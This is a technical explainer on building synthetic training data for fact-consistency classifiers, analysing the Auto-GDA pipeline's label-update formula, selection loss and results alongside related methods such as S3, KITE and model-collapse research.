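With r₀ = 0.9 and t = 0.95, each edit moves the score a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.5. The score falls to 0.86 after one edit, 0.824 after two and 0.736 after five. An unsupported claim that starts at 0.1 rises by the same amount, to 0.264 after five edits. As long as t is above 0.5, the score approaches 0.5 without crossing it.

A score near 0.5 after many edits means that the correct label is no longer known, not that the claim is ambiguous. Leemann and colleagues point out that human annotators might still agree completely about it. In practice, their pipeline runs for one or two rounds, so a claim with these scores would fall no lower than 0.824.

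The formula also assumes, rather optimistically, that a later edit is as likely to undo an earlier mistake as to make a new one. If a paraphrase turns "240 people" into "240 engineers", the next paraphrase will probably keep the word "engineers". If no unsupported claim became supported again, the probability after five edits would be 0.9 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.70 instead of 0.736. The difference is small here, but it grows with less reliable edits.

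### Why the teacher compares two claims

The teacher could instead score every edited claim directly against the evidence, but Leemann and colleagues expect it to be more reliable when it compares two short, similar texts.

*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024), by Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, provides some support for this. They took hypotheses that an NLI model had classified correctly and had a language model write five paraphrases of each. They kept a paraphrase only if the same NLI model predicted that it and the original entailed each other. Two annotators checked 100 of these pairs and agreed that 99% were equivalent.

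Even when the NLI models identified a paraphrase as equivalent to the original hypothesis, they often gave the two different verdicts against the same premise. At least one of the five paraphrases led to a different verdict for 12.9% of the hypotheses from MNLI, the dataset the models were trained on, and for 23.7% of those from other datasets. The rate for a single paraphrase would be lower, and some changes were between "contradiction" and "neutral", which both count as unsupported in fact-consistency data.

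Comparing claims is less reliable when the change is subtle. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one small change in each of 80 passages, such as replacing "roughly 1.5 percent" with "exactly 1.5 percent". Four language models judged whether each passage had kept its meaning, first with the rest of the text intact and then after Gemma 4 31B, one of the four, had reworded it. The rewording raised the share of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had the largest increase, approved 60 of 77 reworded passages. In one approval, its response identified the change from "often" to "always" but described it as minor.

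These results don't contradict each other. Most ordinary paraphrases keep the meaning, so most of the ones a teacher approves will be fine, even if it also approves many of the few that change it. Kaliutau tested only passages whose meaning had changed. A teacher with the same weakness would give a high t to some of the edits that matter most, and r would stay too close to its old value.

Leemann and colleagues used NLI models for this comparison, so the error rates of Kaliutau's judges may not apply to those models. Pipelines that do use a language model can easily add a short checklist to the prompt, covering things like negation, frequency and causality. Such a checklist lowered wrong approvals of the reworded passages by 24 to 76 points, and three of the four judges then approved at most one changed passage each.

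### Where the formula goes wrong

Suppose an edit deletes the second sentence of "The Leeds plant opened in 2011. It exports to Norway." The remaining claim is supported. The parent had the label 0 and, say, a certainty score of 0.05. The parent clearly entails its own first sentence, so t might be 0.98. The formula then gives

r′ = 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.068

The deletion removes the only unsupported part of the claim, so the label should change from 0 to 1. But the edited claim keeps the label 0, and the low score makes the wrong label look correct.

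This is a logical problem with the formula, not an experimental finding. If the evidence supports the parent claim, it also supports any edited claim that the parent entails, so the label stays the same. Entailment gives no such guarantee when the parent is unsupported, because an unsupported claim can entail many supported ones, such as any part of it that is true. Leemann and colleagues write that deletion "should preserve the entailment relation as it only removes information". This is true of supported claims, apart from the loss of context that they also mention.

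An appendix to their paper writes the same update using the probability that an edit reverses the label. This version is correct if that probability is the same for supported and unsupported parent claims. The problem arises when an entailment score replaces the probability.

Sancheti and colleagues list what happens to the label of an NLI example when someone paraphrases the hypothesis. Applied to claims, their rules for equivalent and shorter versions are the first two rows of this table:

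| Edited claim | Parent supported | Parent unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Means the same as the parent | supported | unsupported |
| Contains less, so the parent entails it | supported | could be either |
| Contains more, so it entails the parent | could be either | unsupported |

Both cells in the last row are marked unknown, but the label in the right-hand cell follows from the definitions. Evidence that supports the longer claim must also support the shorter claim that the longer one entails.

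The formula handles the first row well. In the second row, it treats the unsupported parent's label as almost certain to survive, although the edit may have removed the error. Either a deletion or a paraphrase can remove an error. For example, the unsupported claim "The plant employs 420 people" entails "The plant employs more than 200 people", which the evidence supports.

In the third row, the formula makes the opposite mistake with unsupported parents. Suppose the parent is "The Leeds plant exports to Norway", with r = 0.05, and the edited claim is "The Leeds plant exports to Norway and Sweden". The parent doesn't entail the new claim, so t might be 0.05. The formula gives

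r′ = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905

The formula therefore gives the claim a very high probability of being supported, although the edit has only added a second unsupported detail. Its second term, (1 − r)(1 − t), is based on the assumption that editing an unsupported claim makes it supported whenever the parent claim doesn't entail the edited one.

The deletion error is worse for the training data. The pipeline penalises claims whose score and label disagree, so it would probably discard the claim about Norway and Sweden and lose a correctly labelled example. In the deletion example, the score agrees with the wrong label, so the pipeline would probably keep the claim. A student trained on many such claims would learn to reject supported statements.

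Supported parents can have a milder problem, because the evidence may contain information that the parent omits. The Paris example that Leemann and colleagues use to explain their formula shows this. The parent says that Paris, the capital of France, has 2.1 million inhabitants, and the edited claim says that a capital in Europe has 2.1 million inhabitants. The evidence states that France is in Europe, but the parent doesn't. A teacher that judged only by the parent's text would give this edit a low t, and the pipeline might lose a correct and fairly difficult example.

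Deletion reverses a label more often when the claim is short. If only one sentence contains an error, deleting a sentence at random removes the error half of the time in a two-sentence claim and a fifth of the time in a five-sentence claim. The damage was evidently limited on RAGTruth's questions, where deletion alone still improved the average ROC-AUC, but it could be greater for a system that gives short answers.

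One possible remedy is a second comparison, in the other direction. Let s be the teacher's score that the edited claim entails its parent. If the parent is unsupported and the edited claim entails it, then the edited claim is unsupported too. If the scores are accurate and independent of r, the probability that the edited claim is supported must therefore be between

r × t and 1 − (1 − r) × s

For a faithful paraphrase of the claim about Norway, with r = 0.05 and both t and s at 0.98, this gives a range of 0.049 to 0.069, so the old label is safe to keep. For the deletion, s might be only 0.03, because "The Leeds plant opened in 2011" doesn't mention Norway. The range is then 0.049 to 0.97, so the two comparisons can't determine the label. The pipeline could discard such claims or score them against the evidence. The check adds one comparison of two short texts per edit, and its effect on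 a trained classifier still needs testing.

### Checking the evidence again

Scoring an edited claim directly against the evidence avoids the logical problem, because the score doesn't depend on whether the parent was supported. A reasonably good teacher would accept "The Leeds plant opened in 2011". Direct scoring can also correct a mistake in the parent's score, which the update formula would pass on to all twelve edited versions.

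The time needed to check edited claims depends mainly on the teacher. Leemann and colleagues generated 5,032 claims for RAGTruth's questions, so twelve edits of each make 60,384 edited claims in the first round. They also timed several models on batches of 50 claims with their evidence. At those speeds, checking all the edited claims would take Vectara's model about 23 minutes, AlignScore two and a half hours, and GPT-4o more than six hours unless many requests ran in parallel. The whole editing step took 26 minutes. Time is therefore a good reason not to use a large language model for every check, but not a strong reason to avoid a fast NLI model.

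Accuracy is a more serious concern, because edits that keep the meaning can change a classifier's score. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o edit summaries of stories, court judgments and research papers in seven ways that should not affect whether they were supported. The edits changed the scores from all six metrics to some extent. AlignScore, one of Leemann and colleagues' teachers, gave much lower scores to paraphrased and shortened summaries of court judgments. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model was far more stable, although it had trouble when an edit expressed the same fact with a negation.

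A pipeline that used AlignScore to check paraphrases of legal claims might therefore reject many good ones, mainly those whose wording had changed most. That would reduce the variety that the edits were supposed to add.

A faster compromise is to check the evidence again only for deletions from unsupported claims, where the update formula is least reliable. Deletions make up three of the twelve edits, and about half of the parent claims are unsupported, so these cases are about an eighth of the total. For RAGTruth's questions, that is roughly 7,500 claims, which AlignScore could check in about 19 minutes and GPT-4o in about 48. This would cover the edit most likely to remove an error, but it would miss paraphrases and refilled gaps that also remove one.

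### Tests with wrong labels and noisy scores

Leemann and colleagues ran two experiments on how unreliable labels and scores affect their pipeline. In the first, the LFQA-Verification test, they reversed half of the initial labels. About 10% of the selected claims came from examples with reversed labels, and the student's ROC-AUC fell by 0.011. The size of that drop is uncertain because the standard deviations over five runs were 0.007 to 0.009 and the test set is very small.

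The 10% is close to the best result possible. For each piece of evidence, the pipeline chose four claims from four originals and their edits. If the reversals were random, all four originals would have the wrong label for about one piece of evidence in sixteen. The pipeline would then have no correctly labelled claims to choose from, and these cases alone would make up about 6% of the selected data.

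This is good evidence that the pipeline can recover from a generator that ignores its instructions, but much weaker evidence about label drift. Reversing a label doesn't change the certainty score, which comes from comparing the claim with the evidence. The teacher was AlignScore, which ranks claims well on this dataset, so most of the reversed labels would have disagreed clearly with their scores. But after a deletion that removes the only error, the label and the score are both wrong and agree with each other, so the pipeline has no disagreement to detect. The experiment also used only one round of editing, so it couldn't show how mistakes build up over several edits.

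In the second experiment, Leemann and colleagues added noise directly to the certainty scores. They calculated the scores with DeBERTa, Vectara's model and AlignScore in turn, raised the noise level from 0 to 0.5, and averaged the results over three runs. Noise lowered the student's ROC-AUC when the scores came from the best teacher. With the other two teachers, it didn't lower ROC-AUC and may have raised it. All the results were between roughly 0.815 and 0.84, so even large amounts of noise changed ROC-AUC only modestly.

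Performance improved again at high noise levels. Leemann and colleagues explain that the pipeline then ignored nearly all the edited claims and selected the original prompted ones, which are fairly good training data on their own. The student's score is therefore a poor measure of how accurately the pipeline tracks drift, because a pipeline that stops using edited claims can do almost as well as one that tracks their labels correctly.

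The noise also differed from the formula's own errors, because random noise raises some scores and lowers others, while the formula gives too low a score every time an edit removes the error from an unsupported claim. A teacher that regularly overlooks changes such as "often" to "always" also errs in one direction. To measure such errors, a developer would have to label a sample of edited claims by hand and count the wrong labels separately for each type of edit and for supported and unsupported parent claims.

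## Repeating the cycle of editing and selection

A pipeline can edit claims repeatedly, selecting which ones to keep after each round. Leemann and colleagues' version, Auto-GDA (Automatic Generative Domain Adaptation), works through the target domain one piece of evidence at a time. It needs some real claims about each piece, labelled or not, and a student already trained on general NLI.

### The loop step by step

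For each piece of evidence, Auto-GDA does the following:

1. Draw K labels at random, with even odds of 0 and 1, and have the generator write a claim for each label.
2. Have the teacher compare each claim with the evidence and give it a certainty score r.
3. Make twelve edited versions of every claim. Each inherits its parent's label, and a comparison of the two texts updates r.
4. Put the K old claims and the 12K new ones into one pool, calculate a loss for each, and keep the K claims with the lowest loss.
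5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds.

The program then merges the surviving claims for all the evidence into one dataset and trains the student on it once.

Each selection keeps K claims, where K is 4 for LFQA-Verification, 8 for both parts of RAGTruth and 32 for SummEdits. This is one claim in 13, so for a RAGTruth question it keeps 8 out of 104. Claims selected in the first round are edited in the second, so after two rounds a claim may be up to two edits away from what the generator wrote. Unedited claims remain candidates in every round, and many reach the final dataset.

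Because the old claims remain in the pool, the total loss of the selected claims can't rise from one round to the next. A falling loss therefore shows that the data is getting better only if the loss is a good measure of quality.

### What the loss measures

The loss for a claim with label y and certainty score r is

L = d² + λ_d × D(r, y) − λ_u × U

The first term, d², is the squared distance to the nearest real claim about the same evidence. The distance is between lists of numbers that a small language model, Sentence-T5, produces for each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a claim that resembles a real one has a small d.

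D(r, y) is a penalty for uncertain labels. It is 0 when the certainty score agrees completely with the label, and it grows with the difference between them.

U is the student's cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the student assigns to the claim's label. The loss subtracts U, so selection favours difficult claims, meaning those with low p. Auto-GDA doesn't retrain the student between rounds, so difficulty is always measured with the initial student.

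The weights λ_d and λ_u set how much the label penalty and the difficulty count relative to the distance.

### Deriving the loss from distribution matching

Leemann and colleagues derive this loss by aiming to make the synthetic data resemble correctly labelled real data. For one piece of evidence, let p(c, y) be the distribution of the selected claims and their labels, and q(c, y) the distribution of real claims and their true labels. The selection should minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, minus a reward for difficulty. The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical, and it grows when p gives high probability to claim-label pairs that are rare under q.

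A standard rule splits the divergence into a part about the claims and a part about their labels:

KL(p(c, y) ‖ q(c, y)) = KL(p(c) ‖ q(c)) + average over c of KL(p(y | c) ‖ q(y | c))

For the claims, they assume that the probability of a text falls with its distance from the nearest real claim:

q(c) = (1/Z) × exp(−d² / σ²)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and σ sets how far a text may be from a real claim and still count as realistic. p(c) is represented as a set of narrow bell curves, one centred on each selected claim. As the curves narrow, the average of −log q(c) approaches the average of d²/σ² plus a constant. Multiplying everything by σ² gives the distance term a weight of 1 and the label term a weight of σ², which is λ_d.

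The divergence also contains the average of log p(c), the only part that could have rewarded variety, but Leemann and colleagues treat it as a constant. If the bell curves had some width, the curves of two similar claims would overlap, which would raise log p(c) and therefore the divergence. But the curves are extremely narrow, so those of two different claims don't overlap, however similar the claims are.

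This simplification makes selection faster, because the loss becomes a sum of separate scores and the program only has to sort the claims. But it doesn't penalize near-duplicates. If one sentence about the Leeds plant scores well, its paraphrases probably will too, and they could take all eight places.

Even exact duplicates, such as repeated deletions of a two-sentence claim, can survive because they have the same loss and the published algorithm doesn't remove them. The algorithm also doesn't balance the labels, so all eight selected claims could have the same label.

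### The penalty for uncertain labels

The label part of the divergence depends on φ, the true probability that the claim is supported. φ is unknown, and the certainty score r is an estimate of it. Leemann and colleagues represent the uncertainty in φ with a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters so that the mean is r and the peak is at the assigned label.

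For a claim with label 1, their formula for a peak at 1 sets β = 1. The density is then α × φ^(α − 1), and its mean is α/(α + 1). Setting the mean equal to r gives

α = r / (1 − r)

The synthetic data gives the label 1 with certainty, so for a known φ the divergence would be −log φ. Averaging over the possible values of φ gives the penalty:

D(r, 1) = −∫₀¹ log φ × α φ^(α − 1) dφ = 1/α = (1 − r)/r, for r ≥ 0.5

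For a claim with label 0, the same argument applies with φ and r replaced by 1 − φ and 1 − r:

D(r, 0) = r/(1 − r), for r ≤ 0.5

With label 1, the penalty is 0.05 at r = 0.95, 0.25 at r = 0.8, and 1 at r = 0.5, where the Beta distribution is flat. If r were the exact probability instead of an estimate, the divergence would be −log r, which is only 0.69 at r = 0.5.

The derivation doesn't cover scores on the opposite side of 0.5 from the label, because no Beta distribution then has both the required mean and the required peak. Leemann and colleagues nevertheless plot the penalty for all values of r, and it rises steeply when score and label disagree. A natural extension is to apply the same formulas to these scores, which gives a claim with label 1 and r = 0.2 a penalty of 4.

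The penalty also grows slightly with each edit. If r starts at 0.9 and every edit has a 0.95 probability of keeping the label, the penalty rises from 0.11 to 0.16 after one edit and 0.21 after two. When the two weights are equal, an edit offsets the increase if it raises the student's cross-entropy by about 0.05.

### A worked selection

Leemann and colleagues recommend setting both weights to the same value, between 20 and 50, when there is little budget for tuning. Suppose both are 20, and three claims about the Leeds plant compete for one place. The evidence supports all three:

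- A is an original claim, "The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps", with label 1.
- B is a paraphrase, "The factory in Leeds has a staff of 240 and makes pumps for hospitals", also with label 1.
- C is "The Leeds plant opened in 2011", with label 0. It is what remains of an unsupported claim after an edit deleted the sentence "It exports to Norway", and it has inherited the wrong label.

These are invented but plausible values:

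| Claim | d² | Label | r | Penalty | Cross-entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.35 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.163 | 0.60 | −8.39 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 3.00 | −58.29 |

For B, the calculation is 0.35 + 20 × 0.163 − 20 × 0.60 = −8.39. B beats A because the student is less sure about it, which is how the loss should work. But C beats both by a wide margin, even though its label is wrong.

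A cross-entropy of 3.0 means that the student assigns a probability of only 5% to the label 0 and 95% to the claim being supported. The claim is supported, so the label is wrong. High cross-entropy shows only that the student's prediction differs from the label. Examples with high cross-entropy always include some with wrong labels, and the better the student is, the larger their share will be.

The label penalty should exclude such claims, but it depends on r, and the update formula gives C a low score because it counts the deletion as harmless. If a teacher had compared C with the evidence and given it 0.95, the penalty would have been 19 and the loss about 320 under the extended formula, and C would have ranked last. Changing the weights is less effective than improving the score, because with the values in the table, C ranks below A only if λ_d is more than about 145 times λ_u.

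Even an accurate teacher doesn't always prevent the problem. Suppose a supported claim is wrongly labelled 0, the teacher gives it a score of 0.6, and the student assigns a 90% probability that it is supported. The penalty is 1.5 and the cross-entropy is 2.3, so with equal weights of 20 they lower the loss by 16. The claim would rank ahead of B, although both models' scores favour the correct answer over its label.

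### What editing and selection add

The clearest test of the loop compares DeBERTa students trained on different versions of the data. The figures are ROC-AUC, and all the synthetic datasets for a task are the same size:

| Training data | RAGTruth summaries | RAGTruth questions | LFQA-Verification | SummEdits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.782 | 0.530 | 0.645 | 0.876 | 0.708 |
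| Prompted claims | 0.799 | 0.826 | 0.934 | 0.872 | 0.858 |
| Prompted and edited claims, chosen at random | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.835 |
| Prompted and edited claims, chosen by loss | 0.837 | 0.867 | 0.925 | 0.883 | 0.878 |
| Human-labelled claims | 0.842 | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.885 |

The full loop raised the average by 0.170. The prompted claims contributed 0.150 of that before any editing, and editing and selection added the other 0.020. The largest gains from editing and selection were on the two RAGTruth tasks, at about 0.04 per task, several times the standard deviation between runs. The gain on SummEdits was 0.011. The score on LFQA-Verification fell by 0.009, too small a change to interpret with 65 test examples.

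It isn't clear how much of the 0.020 comes from the edits. Selection lets the teacher reject claims whose labels look wrong, and it could do the same for a large pool of unedited claims. A fair test would generate 13 times as many unedited claims as needed and select among them with the same loss. Leemann and colleagues tried larger sets of prompted claims but trained on all of them. Their results therefore show that this kind of selection makes edited claims useful, but leave open whether editing is the best way to produce the claims to select from.

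The whole pipeline also helps some student models more than others. The average rose from 0.739 to 0.852 for BART, another encoder-based model, but only from 0.699 to 0.762 for a small Flan-T5.

Older ways of adapting a model to unlabelled text did much worse. Leemann and colleagues tried three of them on DeBERTa: continuing its pre-training on text from the target domain, training it to give stable answers when its input changes slightly, and aligning the statistics of its internal representations across domains. These methods averaged between 0.768 and 0.775. This is probably because a tiny change can reverse a claim's label, so the student needs labelled examples of such changes as well as exposure to the target text.

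These examples have to come from the right domain. In a separate test, Leemann and colleagues took a newer DeBERTa model, already trained on three fact-checking and paraphrase datasets, and scored it on RAGTruth. Further training on SummEdits barely changed its ROC-AUC, from 0.735 to 0.737, whereas training on synthetic RAGTruth claims raised it to 0.844. A developer with several domains may therefore need a separate student model for each.

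The original paper supports Auto-GDA largely by comparing the DeBERTa student with GPT-4o, which ranked claims slightly better but was much slower. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the student's balanced accuracy was 77.8%, against 74.4% for GPT-4o. That was impressive for such a small model at the time, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current language models are much stronger.

### Which parts of the loss matter

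Leemann and colleagues also tested selection with only one of the three terms at a time:

| Task | All terms | Distance only | Label penalty only | Difficulty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFQA-Verification | 0.925 | 0.916 | 0.919 | 0.917 |
| SummEdits | 0.883 | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.881 |
| RAGTruth questions | 0.861 | 0.805 | 0.860 | 0.587 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.827 | 0.756 | 0.814 | 0.823 |
| Average | 0.874 | 0.839 | 0.865 | 0.802 |

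The original table has the names of the two RAGTruth rows the other way round, probably by mistake. In the main results, the full loss scored 0.867 on questions and 0.837 on summaries, so assigning 0.861 to questions and 0.827 to summaries, as shown here, fits much better. The paper's table of running times also lists the questions dataset under the name of the summaries dataset. The averages are the same either way. Each RAGTruth figure comes from a single run.

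The label penalty accounted for most of the improvement. Used alone, it averaged 0.865, better than prompted claims without editing. Distance alone averaged 0.839, about the same as choosing at random (0.835). Distance may still help in combination with the other terms, but showing that would require a test that removes one term at a time.

Selecting claims only by difficulty worked well on three tasks but failed badly on the RAGTruth questions, where the student reached only 0.587. Wrong labels may be one reason, since this version has no penalty to keep them out. The selected claims may also have nearly all had the same label. The untrained student's balanced accuracy on these questions was 50.5%, about what it would get by giving almost every claim the same verdict. If it did that, the claims it got wrong would nearly all have the opposite label, and training on them wouldn't teach it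 to separate the two classes.

On SummEdits, by contrast, selecting by difficulty alone worked nearly as well as the full loss and better than the label penalty. This suggests mislabelled claims like C were rare in that pool or did little damage, although Leemann and colleagues don't report how many of the selected labels were wrong.

### Tuning, labels and running time

Auto-GDA trains the student without human labels, but it needs some to choose its settings. For each task, an automatic search tried 50 configurations, training a student with each one and measuring its ROC-AUC on a small labelled validation set. The same labels helped to choose the main teacher.

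| Task | Validation labels | λ_d | λ_u | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | 125 | 198.85 | 19.51 | 2 |
| RAGTruth questions | 143 | 32.67 | 20.57 | 2 |
| LFQA-Verification | 35 | 25.27 | 6.83 | 1 |
| SummEdits | 60 | 0.02 | 92.11 | 1 |

The best value of λ_d differs by a factor of almost 10,000 between tasks, and for SummEdits the selected weights made the label penalty negligible. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in the data, but much of it could be chance. With 35 validation claims split evenly between the labels, a ROC-AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of 50 configurations may have scored highest by chance. In the worked example, the mislabelled claim C would rank first with all four pairs of weights.

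A developer could also use the validation labels for training. When Leemann and colleagues did this, DeBERTa averaged about 0.83. On SummEdits, 60 human labels gave a score of 0.890, slightly above the 0.883 from the full loop. On the RAGTruth questions, 143 labels gave only 0.750, so the synthetic data was far more useful there. Trying a few dozen real labels first takes little work and shows whether a larger pipeline is worth building.

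Running the pipeline once, with a single round of editing, took about seven minutes for LFQA-Verification and just over an hour for the RAGTruth questions on one Nvidia V100, a graphics card from 2017. For RAGTruth, writing the claims took 11 minutes, editing and scoring them took 26, selection took 19 and training the student took 7. The times depend heavily on how quickly the language model's provider responds.

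Tuning takes much longer. If every configuration needs a new selection and a new student, testing 50 configurations would take about 22 hours for the RAGTruth questions. Using the recommended weights avoids most of that time, but the published results come from tuned weights.

### Learning from the student's mistakes

Auto-GDA looks for difficult claims in a pool of synthetic ones, whose labels may be wrong. Wang, Zhou and Sachan (2023), in *Let's Synthesize Step by Step*, start instead from mistakes that the student makes on human-labelled examples. Their method, S3, works as follows:

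1. A language model writes an initial training set.
2. The student trains on it and takes a test on a small set of real, labelled examples.
3. For each example the student gets wrong, the language model writes a similar one with the same label.
4. The new examples join the training set, and a fresh copy of the student trains on everything. Steps 2 to 4 usually run twice.

Suppose the student accepts the claim "The Leeds plant employs 240 people, most of them engineers", which people labelled unsupported. The language model then receives the evidence, the claim and its label, and might write a new example: "The Leeds plant makes hospital pumps, most of them for export." If this mistake is typical, the student learns from the new examples to check details at the end of a sentence.

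Human labels make the student's mistakes much more informative, because the student is usually wrong when it disagrees with them. The language model can still write a new claim that doesn't fit the label assigned to it. Retraining also lets each round target mistakes that the current student still makes.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the generator and DistilBERT, a small encoder, as the student. They tested the method on several tasks, including RTE, an NLI dataset, and QNLI, where the student decides whether a paragraph answers a question. The figures are accuracy in percent:

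| Training data | RTE | QNLI | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled | 58.1 | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| Prompted | 59.9 | 71.2 | 84.3 |
| Prompted, plus imitations of all validation examples | 64.3 | 78.3 | 87.9 |
| Prompted, plus imitations of the student's mistakes | 73.3 | 79.9 | 89.0 |

The third row is the important comparison because it uses the same labelled examples and a similar amount of synthetic data. Concentrating on mistakes added nine points on RTE but less than two on the other tasks, so most of the improvement on QNLI and IMDb came from imitating real examples of any kind.

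The 15.17% improvement over human-labelled data in the abstract of *Let's Synthesize Step by Step* is for RTE alone. RTE has only about 2,500 human-labelled training examples, while S3 generated 33,600. On QNLI, which has 105,000 human-labelled examples, the student trained on human labels scored eight points higher than the one trained on S3's data.

The method also suggests why more prompted claims don't always help. A generator with a fixed prompt always draws from the same distribution, so a larger sample is no closer to the real data. Imitating mistakes changes the distribution by adding the missing kinds of example. In their theoretical argument, Wang and colleagues assume that the language model can reproduce exactly what is missing, which is optimistic. Repeating the process is meant to correct for this.

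Applying S3 to fact consistency would require more labels than most developers start with. A student with 80% accuracy would make only about 29 mistakes on the 143 validation examples for RAGTruth questions, and imitations of 29 claims would soon become repetitive. The developer would also need a separate labelled set to measure progress, because a student trained on imitations of the validation examples will tend to do well on those examples.

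*A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar approach, LLM2LLM, which trains a student model on an initial dataset, identifies the student's errors, and has a larger language model write new examples based on them.

### What could go wrong over many rounds

In a test with three rounds, the student's ROC-AUC rose as Auto-GDA's loss fell, and Leemann and colleagues chose two rounds because the loss stopped improving after that. Their results do not cover ten or more rounds. Other research has studied longer loops, mostly ones in which a generative model trains on its own output.

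The main concern with repeating the cycle is model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model doing much worse than it would after training on the same amount of natural data. Other studies define it as a loss of variety, in which rare kinds of example gradually disappear.

Auto-GDA's generator and editing tools never train on the claims they produce, so it isn't a typical case. But each round does start from the claims selected in the previous round, and the distance term favours claims near a small number of real ones. The RAGTruth datasets contain about six real claims per piece of evidence, and LFQA-Verification contains only two.

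Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) analyse what this kind of selection does over time in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. In their mathematical model, every example is a point, and the generator is a bell curve. Each round adds new points from the generator to all the earlier ones and fits a new curve to the whole collection.

Without selection, the expected variance settles at about 99% of its original value when each round adds 200 new points. But if each round keeps only the new points nearest to a fixed target, the variance falls towards zero, even though the original data stays in the collection. It falls at least as fast as t^(−ψ), where t is the number of rounds and ψ is a positive number that tends to be larger when selection is stricter. At that rate, if ψ were 0.5, a hundred times as many rounds would reduce the variance to a tenth.

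Qiao and colleagues also ran ten rounds with image generators, keeping a quarter of the new images each time. They measured recall, which is how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, choosing images near the centre of an unrepresentative reference set gave lower recall than random choice (0.35 against 0.48). On CelebA, a set of faces, the same method gave higher recall than random choice (0.46 against 0.28). Selection towards a narrow target therefore doesn't always reduce variety in practice.

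The theorem doesn't apply directly to Auto-GDA either. A claim only has to be close to one of the real claims, so the selected claims can cluster around several points instead of one. The dataset also covers dozens or hundreds of pieces of evidence, which add variety. Over one or two rounds, near-duplicates are a more immediate risk than full collapse. With more rounds and few real claims, the theorem is a good reason to monitor variety.

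Qiao and colleagues' selection rule could reduce repetition. In their setting, several organisations each hold part of the real data and score the synthetic examples against it. The value of a selection is the sum over organisations of log(1 + s), where s is the total score an organisation gives the selected examples. Because of the logarithm, each further example of the same kind adds less value.

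In Auto-GDA, each real claim could take the place of an organisation. If every good match scores 1, the first synthetic claim near a real one would add 0.69 to the selection's value, and the fifth only 0.18. Repeatedly adding the claim that increases the value most is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. This would be slower than sorting the claims once, but it would make the loop less likely to fill all eight places with versions of one sentence.

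### Choosing examples near the limit of the student's ability

Besides reducing variety, repeated training can make a model worse at some skills while improving others. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems and estimated its mastery of individual skills. It improved at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, but became worse at some weaker ones, such as algebra. Similarly, a fact-consistency classifier could get better at noticing wrong names but worse at noticing wrong causes. A single overall score can hide such a decline, so developers should track each type of error separately.

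Their remedy, KITE, has two stages. It first identifies the model's weak skills from its mistakes and has the model write new problems that require those skills. To avoid standard phrasing, it raises the probability of less likely words according to their rank. Raising the temperature alone made the text more varied but didn't reliably make it more useful for training.

The second stage samples several answers to each problem and measures how much their meanings differ, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns higher probability. KITE keeps problems with moderate disagreement. If the answers all agree, the problem is probably too easy, or the model is confidently wrong. If they differ too much, the problem is probably too hard for the model. A strong external model then supplies the correct answers.

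The gains were modest but consistent. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 71.1 to 72.9, compared with 71.9 after training on human data. A smaller Qwen model improved from 59.5 to 61.5, compared with 60.7 after training on human data.

The same principle would lead to a different choice among the three claims about the Leeds plant. The student gives A and C a 95% probability of being supported and B only 55%. Auto-GDA selects C because its label conflicts with the student's confident prediction. A rule based only on uncertainty would select B, which is correctly labelled and moderately difficult.

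Such a rule would also discard unsupported claims that the student confidently accepts, which are among the most valuable examples if their labels are correct. A better compromise might be to keep the difficulty term but check the hardest claims against the evidence before adding them to the training set. Checking a fifth of the 5,032 claims selected for the RAGTruth questions would take GPT-4o about seven minutes at the speed Leemann and colleagues measured.

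Research on synthetic data more generally supports this kind of checking. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset was much better training data than the full unverified set, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset.

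## How well the trained classifiers detect real errors

A classifier that does well on synthetic test data may have learned to check claims against evidence, or only to recognise how the data was made. Testing it on more examples from the same pipeline can't show which, because they have the same telltale features as the training data. Hiding the evidence or changing the model that writes the errors helps, but the most direct test is on errors that nobody injected.

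### Shortcuts

The simplest shortcut for a classifier is to guess the label from the claim alone. Utama and colleagues tested this by training a classifier without the evidence, and it was 69% accurate on Falsesum's data and 82% accurate on FactCC's. If it labeled every supported claim correctly, it caught about 38% of the unsupported claims in Falsesum's data and about 64% in FactCC's from their wording alone.

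Some shortcuts depend on both the claim and the evidence, so testing a classifier with the evidence hidden doesn't reveal them. For instance, a classifier may reject any claim that shares few words with its evidence. To detect this, a developer needs test claims whose errors come from a different source than the errors in the training data.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort hallucination benchmarks by the origin of their errors:

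- **Natural:** a model does its normal task, and the errors are whatever it happens to get wrong. RAGTruth is an example.
- **Semi-natural:** the errors are the model's own, but researchers have made them more likely. For the PsiloQA dataset, they withheld the text that the model needed to answer the question.
- **Synthetic:** researchers create the error directly, by editing a text or by asking a model for a wrong answer.

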